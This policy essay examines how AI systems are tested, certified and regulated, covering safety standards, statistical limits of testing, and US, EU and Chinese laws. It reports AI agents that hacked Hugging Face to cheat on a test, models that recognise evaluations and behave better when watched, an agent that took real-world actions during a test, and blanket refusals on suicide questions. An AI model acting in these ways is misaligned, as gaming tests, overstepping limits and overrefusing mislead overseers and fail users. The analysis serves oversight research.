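UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers products such as driverless cars that operate without human supervision. The developer writes a safety case rather than following a fixed test, and the standard lists many matters that the case has to address, from unusual road users to poor maintenance. For the reactor, the developer might claim that the learned program can never delay a shutdown, and give as evidence a wiring diagram showing that the program can close the valve but not hold it open. An assessor can check an argument like this without understanding the learned numbers.

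The list in UL 4600 makes it easier to notice what a developer has left out of a safety case, which is a common worry. The developer also has to keep checking after release that the assumptions in the case hold. However, the standard doesn't set a number for how safe the product must be, so two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same case.

Developers update algorithms often, and repeating the whole approval for each update would be slow. For medical software, the FDA lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them, and what risks the changes bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress put it into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in 2024.

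Boubker (2022) examined the 2019 proposal in *When Medical Devices Have a Mind of Their Own*. Under the proposal, a developer could not have used a plan to turn a low-risk program for managing scars into one that diagnoses melanoma, and changes outside the plan would have needed a new submission. Boubker thought the proposal put effective limits on software that keeps learning, but paid too little attention to patient data, cybersecurity, and making sure that devices were safe and effective.

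A similar plan for the reactor might allow monthly retraining, as long as each new version caught every runaway reaction in a fixed set of past cases and raised no more false alarms than the old one. After thirty rounds, though, the program might be very good at those cases and no better at new ones. The developer would need to add new cases and keep some secret from the people doing the training.

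### Certifying a company or testing a product

A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for management systems published in December 2023, even if no outsider has tested its AI. An auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses its risks and follows its own procedures. The certificate doesn't include a failure rate, so a hospital that buys a dosing program from a certified company can't use it to tell how often the program gets the dose wrong.

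Procedures still matter. OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after a warning, and a better test of the models wouldn't have corrected that decision. An auditor who had asked who could stop a test, and on what grounds, might have helped. But a buyer, or later a court, may wrongly treat a certificate for procedures as evidence about the product.

### The European standards

The European Union's AI Act depends heavily on standards. If a high-risk AI system meets a standard that the EU has officially recognised, the law presumes that the system meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes delays in writing these standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The EU has since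 postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready.

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July, legal effect from October 14 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication listed for January 12, 2027 |
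| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |

The dates for quality management come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and those for cybersecurity from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 35 AI standards under development, not all of them for the AI Act.

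The quality management standard EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, deals with a company's procedures. It changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims with the line "This standard changes everything." The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A company that follows the standard still has to show by other means that its product is accurate and safe.

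CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is closer to the steps for the reactor. It starts with the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, including interaction with other AI systems. It then covers hazards, risk estimates, test plans, controls and, finally, monitoring after sale. But the draft doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, so each company has to set its own criteria. Two companies could use very different pass marks for the same kind of product and both comply.

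The draft gives a procedure for choosing a pass mark but doesn't set a common one. This is understandable, because it applies to AI systems in general, and no single failure rate would make sense for both hiring software and a power grid. It also covers fundamental rights, for which there is no obvious equivalent of dangerous failures per hour. The draft allows other standards or regulations to require more specific methods, but without them Europe will have no common pass mark.

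The standards bodies have also taken shortcuts to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure from October 2025 that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in its public consultation. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that small groups of experts who were already active would finish the drafts. These changes should save time, but a mistake found during the consultation may not be fixed until the second edition.

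Outsiders also can't easily see who is making these choices. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the committee shares its minutes and participant list only with participants, and the Commission cited data protection and copyright when a complainant asked about the minutes. The Ombudsman's inquiry ended on November 25, 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still called for more openness. That seems right, since the people who write a safety standard partly decide how much risk everybody else will bear. The Commission at least reviews each finished standard against the AI Act before giving it legal effect, according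 to its *General FAQ*.

### Shared tests for frontier models

Standards for frontier models are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't bring the same legal presumption as following a standard.

ETSI, another European standards body, has published minimum cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, EN 304 223. They cover threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and instructions hidden in a model's input. When ETSI released the standard in December 2025, the method for checking whether a product conformed was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard is mainly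 about protecting AI from attackers, and a well-protected model could still be able to attack somebody else.

Public institutes have made more progress with shared tools. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, free software for running tests on models. Later that year the institute and its American and Singaporean counterparts all tested the same Meta model in a trial exercise. Shared software helps different laboratories run a test the same way, but someone still has to decide which dangers to test for and what score should block a release.

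Even tests with the same name can differ. The agents that broke into Hugging Face expected their test to check for cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't. A model's score can also depend on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on. A useful standard would have to set these conditions, or at least require developers to report them. It would also need an agreed pass mark. Without one, frontier developers mostly rely on thresholds in their own safety policies, which they can revise.

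## How much does passing a test prove?

Suppose engineers test a reactor's shutdown system 100 times, and the valve closes every time. The system may be nearly perfect, but a system that fails one time in 50 would also pass all 100 tests about 13% of the time. A clean record can only put an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, and that limit depends on the number of tests.

### The 3/n rule

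Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which failure rates would make such a record a surprise, and count anything with a chance below 5% as a surprise. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

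p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean trials the exact formula gives 2.95%, and the shortcut gives 3%. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would turn up less than one time in twenty, which is not the same as a 95% chance that the system is safe.

The number of clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate above some level is therefore about three divided by that level. The reactor's target of one failure in 5,000 requires 15,000 clean trials, which a test bench could run in under two weeks at one a minute. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million requires about three million. Tutt's limit for driverless cars, 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, requires about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. A single fatal accident during testing would raise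 that to about 420 million miles.

A system's past record is also weaker evidence about its future than people might expect. Suppose an assessor began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and has since learned only that the system ran for a year without failing. The chance that it will run for another year without failing is then only one half.

### Cars and aircraft

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how safe they are. They compared the cars with human drivers in 2013, when American roads had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The years in brackets are how long the driving would take a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour.

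| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test cars have a perfect record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

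The last row also assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. This was clearly right for the fleets of the time. Google had 55 cars, which had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. Operators now have thousands of cars. A fleet of 3,000, averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock, would cover 275 million miles in five months but would need about 17 years to cover 11 billion, and most of those miles would come after release. Injuries are much easier to measure, so a regulator could learn about them early. But a car that rarely crashes might still fail in an unusual way that kills people.

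Aircraft software often has to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

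The two NASA engineers then looked at ways around the problem. One was to track how a program improves as programmers remove bugs, and project the trend forward. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

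Another approach was to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than chance would predict, probably because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. AI models trained on similar data probably share mistakes too, so a second model may not be an independent check on the first.

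Testing does work for systems that act rarely and can run through a test quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testing could meet the same target in 16 days for a program that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. This is another reason to give the reactor a simple backup.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that anyone who sets a numerical safety requirement needs a rigorous demonstration that the software meets it, and observed that the most critical software usually lacks one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself states that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate by statistical testing. The standard still highly recommends such testing at SIL 4.

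Airliners have relied on software for decades with few accidents, which suggests that careful methods can produce reliability that nobody could prove in advance. But most of the evidence for that reliability comes from years of flying after the software was approved.

### When the trials don't match real use

The 3/n rule is optimistic because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, part of a mailing-list discussion among engineers about the RAND figures, Thomas (2016) pointed out that test miles count only if they cover the same range of conditions, with the same frequency, as the human driving they are compared with. A million miles on dry, wide roads is weak evidence of how often a car will crash on ice.

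Rare combinations of conditions are easy to miss even in a representative sample. Suppose an algorithm makes a fatal error once in ten million uses, the kind of error Tutt worried about. Three million representative trials would have about a 74% chance of missing it. If people used the algorithm 100 million times a day, it would make the error about ten times a day. Testers can look for dangerous combinations deliberately, but just 20 conditions that may each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

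The trials also have to be independent. Replaying the same thousand situations 3,000 times gives three million results, but these count as closer to a thousand trials than to three million. Copies of an AI model can influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so it would be wrong to count each of those agents as a separate trial.

People who want a system to fail are a harder problem, because they don't choose inputs at random. If a trick works with only one phrase in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time and share it. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), every AI system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its experts needed to find a general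 way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is real progress, but several hours is not much to somebody planning a serious crime. For deliberate attacks, the time or money required is probably a more useful measure than a failure rate.

An attacker can also work up to a request slowly. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (2026), Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that a model may respond well to the first message in a conversation but badly by the fifth. Tests that use only single messages would miss this.

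Somebody also has to recognise a failure, which is easy with a stuck valve but not with a chatbot. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide might score very well on a test that counted refusals, but it would fail to direct people in a crisis towards help. Even three million clean answers prove little if the test counts the wrong thing. Ryan reports that seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice, can also change the results.

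Finally, test results can go out of date when developers change a system. Engineers can often work out which results still apply after a small change to hand-written software, but retraining a model may alter millions of learned numbers at once, and nobody can say exactly which results still hold. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network and reported that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also got through a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had got through. Ten attempts are too few to say how much of the difference was luck, but a certificate for the first version would still have been weak evidence about what the second could do.

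### Finding a danger and ruling one out

A test can show that a danger exists much more easily than it can show that there is none, as AISI's results from December 2026 illustrate. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, 2026).

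Twelve runs are few by the standards of this section, but they are plenty for finding a danger. The earlier formula also works in reverse. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. If another model failed all 12, the tester could rule out only a success rate above 22%, and one success in five would be enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

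Even that 22% applies only to the conditions of the test. A model may fail because it had too little computing time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. AISI described its results as the models' minimum abilities, not their upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The institute had also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network. Since it misjudged how long its own test would last, a developer should be slow to conclude from one failed attempt that a model is harmless.

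The successes also have limits as evidence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: the models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was there to respond, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The results show a dangerous ability under these conditions, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

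Developers sometimes acknowledge this asymmetry in how they word their decisions. When early tests of Astra went well, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the cyber level in its safety policy at which a model can attack well-defended systems on its own. It then scaled up its testing of safeguards and security. Wording a rule this way is sensible because it doesn't let a developer treat an inconclusive test as a pass.

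### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike the system considered so far, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that could distinguish an official emissions test from ordinary driving. It used clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. On the road, these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing the laboratory test however many times regulators repeated it. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

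Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to behave this way. An AI model might learn to do so without anyone intending it, since its training data include many descriptions of tests, and developers reward it for doing well on tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The same year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that the tests had made the model look a little better than it was, but doesn't show how it behaved with ordinary users.

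In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might be weakening the tests of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

Running more trials doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those. Three million clean trials then count as at most 300,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate is ten times higher than it seems. If the model recognises every test, the trials put no bound on its failure rate elsewhere. Testers can make tests more realistic or take cases from real use, but they can't easily confirm that the model didn't recognise them as tests.

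Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had recognised that they were in a test, and many attacked in order to cheat on it. A model may also mistake the real world for a test. After an agent in one of its evaluations took real-world actions, AISI said it could not yet be certain how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. AISI could say the behaviour was possible, but not how likely it was elsewhere.

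### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued in its August report that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In October METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on the training meant to give the models good aims.

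METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A weak model may be fairly safe whether its aims are good or bad, so tests of ability can support the conclusion that the risk is low even when the developer has inadequate evidence about the model's aims. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures on AISI's network might have reassured somebody about that model, but they gave no reason to think later models would be safe.

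Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so METR was mostly judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported its claims, rather than testing the models itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A second review, published in November, covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Part of the difficulty, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that the models had scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests in this area. Once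 a model gets nearly everything right, its score can't show how much more it could do.

### What can supplement tests

A developer can add other kinds of evidence, such as simulations and arguments from the system's design, and combine them in a safety case. But the safety case's argument may be wrong. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are improbable enough are often wrong, and not because of bad intent. If an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake is a much bigger worry than the calculated risk.

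Staged release lets a developer collect evidence while limiting the damage. After n uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. If the true rate is no higher than that, another n uses should bring at most about three failures on average, while 100n uses could bring 300. A developer who roughly doubles the use at each stage, and stops when something goes wrong, therefore keeps the likely harm fairly small. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Grazebrook, 2016), an engineer at Airbus asked whether realistic road tests weren't just as risky to the public as a gradual, well-monitored release. Kalra and Paddock similarly favoured pilot studies, with rules that regulators would revise as results came in.

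This reasoning works for cars, where most failures kill only a few people, if any. It doesn't work for systems where a single failure could kill thousands, because even one failure would be too many. It is probably better to limit what those systems can do, as the pressure limit does for the reactor.

The first users also need to resemble the later ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, until a general release in June. The delay gave companies time to secure their systems and Anthropic time to build stronger safeguards. Anthropic probably learned less about how criminals would use the models, because the partners did not include any.

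Monitoring can catch failures that no test included, but only if it is running and somebody acts on what it finds. OpenAI was not running its monitor on its July tests. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse. Developers should test their monitoring too, for example by planting fake violations and counting how many it catches.

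Incident data are most useful when they include near misses, which are more common than deaths and so reveal a pattern sooner. Grazebrook wanted regulators to license driverless cars only if they carried a "black box" recorder. But a count of crashes is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because ten crashes could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on the number of miles driven. The calculation also requires knowing how often people used the system, under what conditions and in which version, and usually only the developer or deployer has that information.

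## Which laws require independent testing, and who can block a release?

As of December 2026, no American law requires the developer of a frontier model to have it tested by an outsider before release. Illinois comes closest, as it will require yearly outside audits from 2028. The European Union will require outside checks of some high-risk systems, mostly those built into products that already need such checks. China has required public chatbots to go through a government review since 2023. The US government has no general power to approve models, but in June it forced a leading developer to take two models offline.

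### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by their use. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants or help run power grids, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring, they can do this assessment themselves. An outside certification body does it mainly when the AI is part of a product that already needs outside certification, and in some cases of biometric identification.

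These duties will apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, described this split while the EU was still negotiating it. The Act excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, such as the 737 MAX's flight software, which aviation law covers.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require outside testers, but companies that sign the Commission's code of practice commit to using independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't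 find anyone qualified.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. But the developer doesn't need permission to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem before it can order a restriction or withdrawal.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law also requires them to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they can comply by saying they used none. Neither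 law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier AI, and Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Yearly audits may be too slow to catch a dangerous model before release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about half a year, so an audit could come after all three were in use. The audits also need not include testing the models.

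### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) cover services that could influence public opinion, which includes most public chatbots. The developer must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can refuse the registration. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets the pass marks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of ordinary ones.

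China has a common pass mark for chatbots, which the draft European standards lack, and its test also penalises chatbots that refuse too often. But much of the test concerns political and other forbidden content. A pass mark that allows one unacceptable answer in ten might be good enough for offensive jokes, but it would be far too low for help with a biological weapon. The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can review chatbots before release and still have an AI industry, but weak evidence that such reviews prevent mass harm.

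| Law | What it covers | Who tests | Is the tester independent? | What failure leads to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, and AI in regulated products | Developer or certification body, depending on the system | Sometimes | No legal sale; authorities can order withdrawal | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The most capable general-purpose models | Developer; the Commission may also test | Not by law; usually under the code | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
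| California SB 53 | Frontier models | Developer | No | No automatic consequence | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Developer | No | No automatic consequence | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Developer, with an outside audit each year from 2028 | The auditor is | An unfavourable audit | Civil fines |
| China's 2023 measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Developer or a firm it hires, then officials | The officials are | No registration, so no public launch | Warnings or suspension |

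The EU sets its maximum penalty at whichever of its two limits is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### How voluntary is American approval?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The final order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or permits.

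Ten days later the government used a different power, imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the halt to June 12 and the end of the controls to June 30. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

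In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

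Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) give that deadline in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and also write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Both descriptions are partly right. No statute makes a developer wait for permission, but for the largest companies review is probably not voluntary in practice. Any developer that refused a government request would risk Commerce using export controls again, and in June those controls kept two of Anthropic's main products off the market for almost three weeks.

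This arrangement is quick. None of the bills in Congress could have stopped a model ten days after becoming law, except perhaps through an emergency order. But the tests are classified, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass. They also can't tell whether officials are acting for safety reasons at all. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. People could therefore reasonably suspect other motives, even if there were none.

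Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has a different objection to relying on goodwill, which is that companies and countries are racing one another, so a company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind. The accord does little about this unless every signatory expects the others to comply.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. It had several proposals by December 2026, but any bill it doesn't pass before its term ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

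| Proposal | Status | Who would test | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, later revised | Private verifiers with a government licence | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December | Private verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary |
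| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | National Security Agency (NSA) | The government, if the developer doesn't follow the NSA's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Private evaluators who register themselves | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, is mainly about control. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to suspend or shut down those systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The requirement seems worthwhile, but someone still has to notice the danger and decide to use the switch. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the hacking test but let it continue.

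*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate party leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

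Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate by the count in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

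### What FRONTIER would check

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed public text. The version that Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced includes two kinds of outside check.

A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. It could pass this audit with a bad plan, as long as it followed it. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a verifier to judge whether the plan and the precautions are good enough.

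"Good enough" has an odd meaning in the bill. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage is

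0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million,

so the benefits are forty times larger, and a verifier could accept a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Few people would accept that chance from an aircraft, however useful the aircraft was. The people who bear the risk may also get few of the benefits.

The rules would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each verifier would propose its own tests and measures when applying for a licence, so two verifiers could judge the same model differently. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, said they wanted the government to set binding safety standards itself. Hashim and colleagues consider the lack of such standards a remaining weakness of the revised FRONTIER Act.

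The July text defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Another flaw is that the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and some would fall below it.

The fines are larger than those in the state laws. A developer that broke the testing or reporting rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

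### Government testers or private verifiers

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk reports that the bill would give the NSA access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter because a tester who knows how a real attack on a power grid works can write a much better test for it. The bill doesn't require the NSA to judge whether a medical chatbot gives lethal advice, a task for which the agency would be a poor choice.

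The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The British AI Security Institute's work with a simulated company network is good evidence that public employees can do this job.

The harder problem is finding enough people. FRONTIER leaves most of the work to private verifiers, but its regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would still have many rules to write. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text creates this office in a single line among the definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and verification would become compulsory a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. The first compulsory assessment would probably be at least a year and a half away.

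Private verifiers can hire faster than a government department, but they need customers. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or common standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

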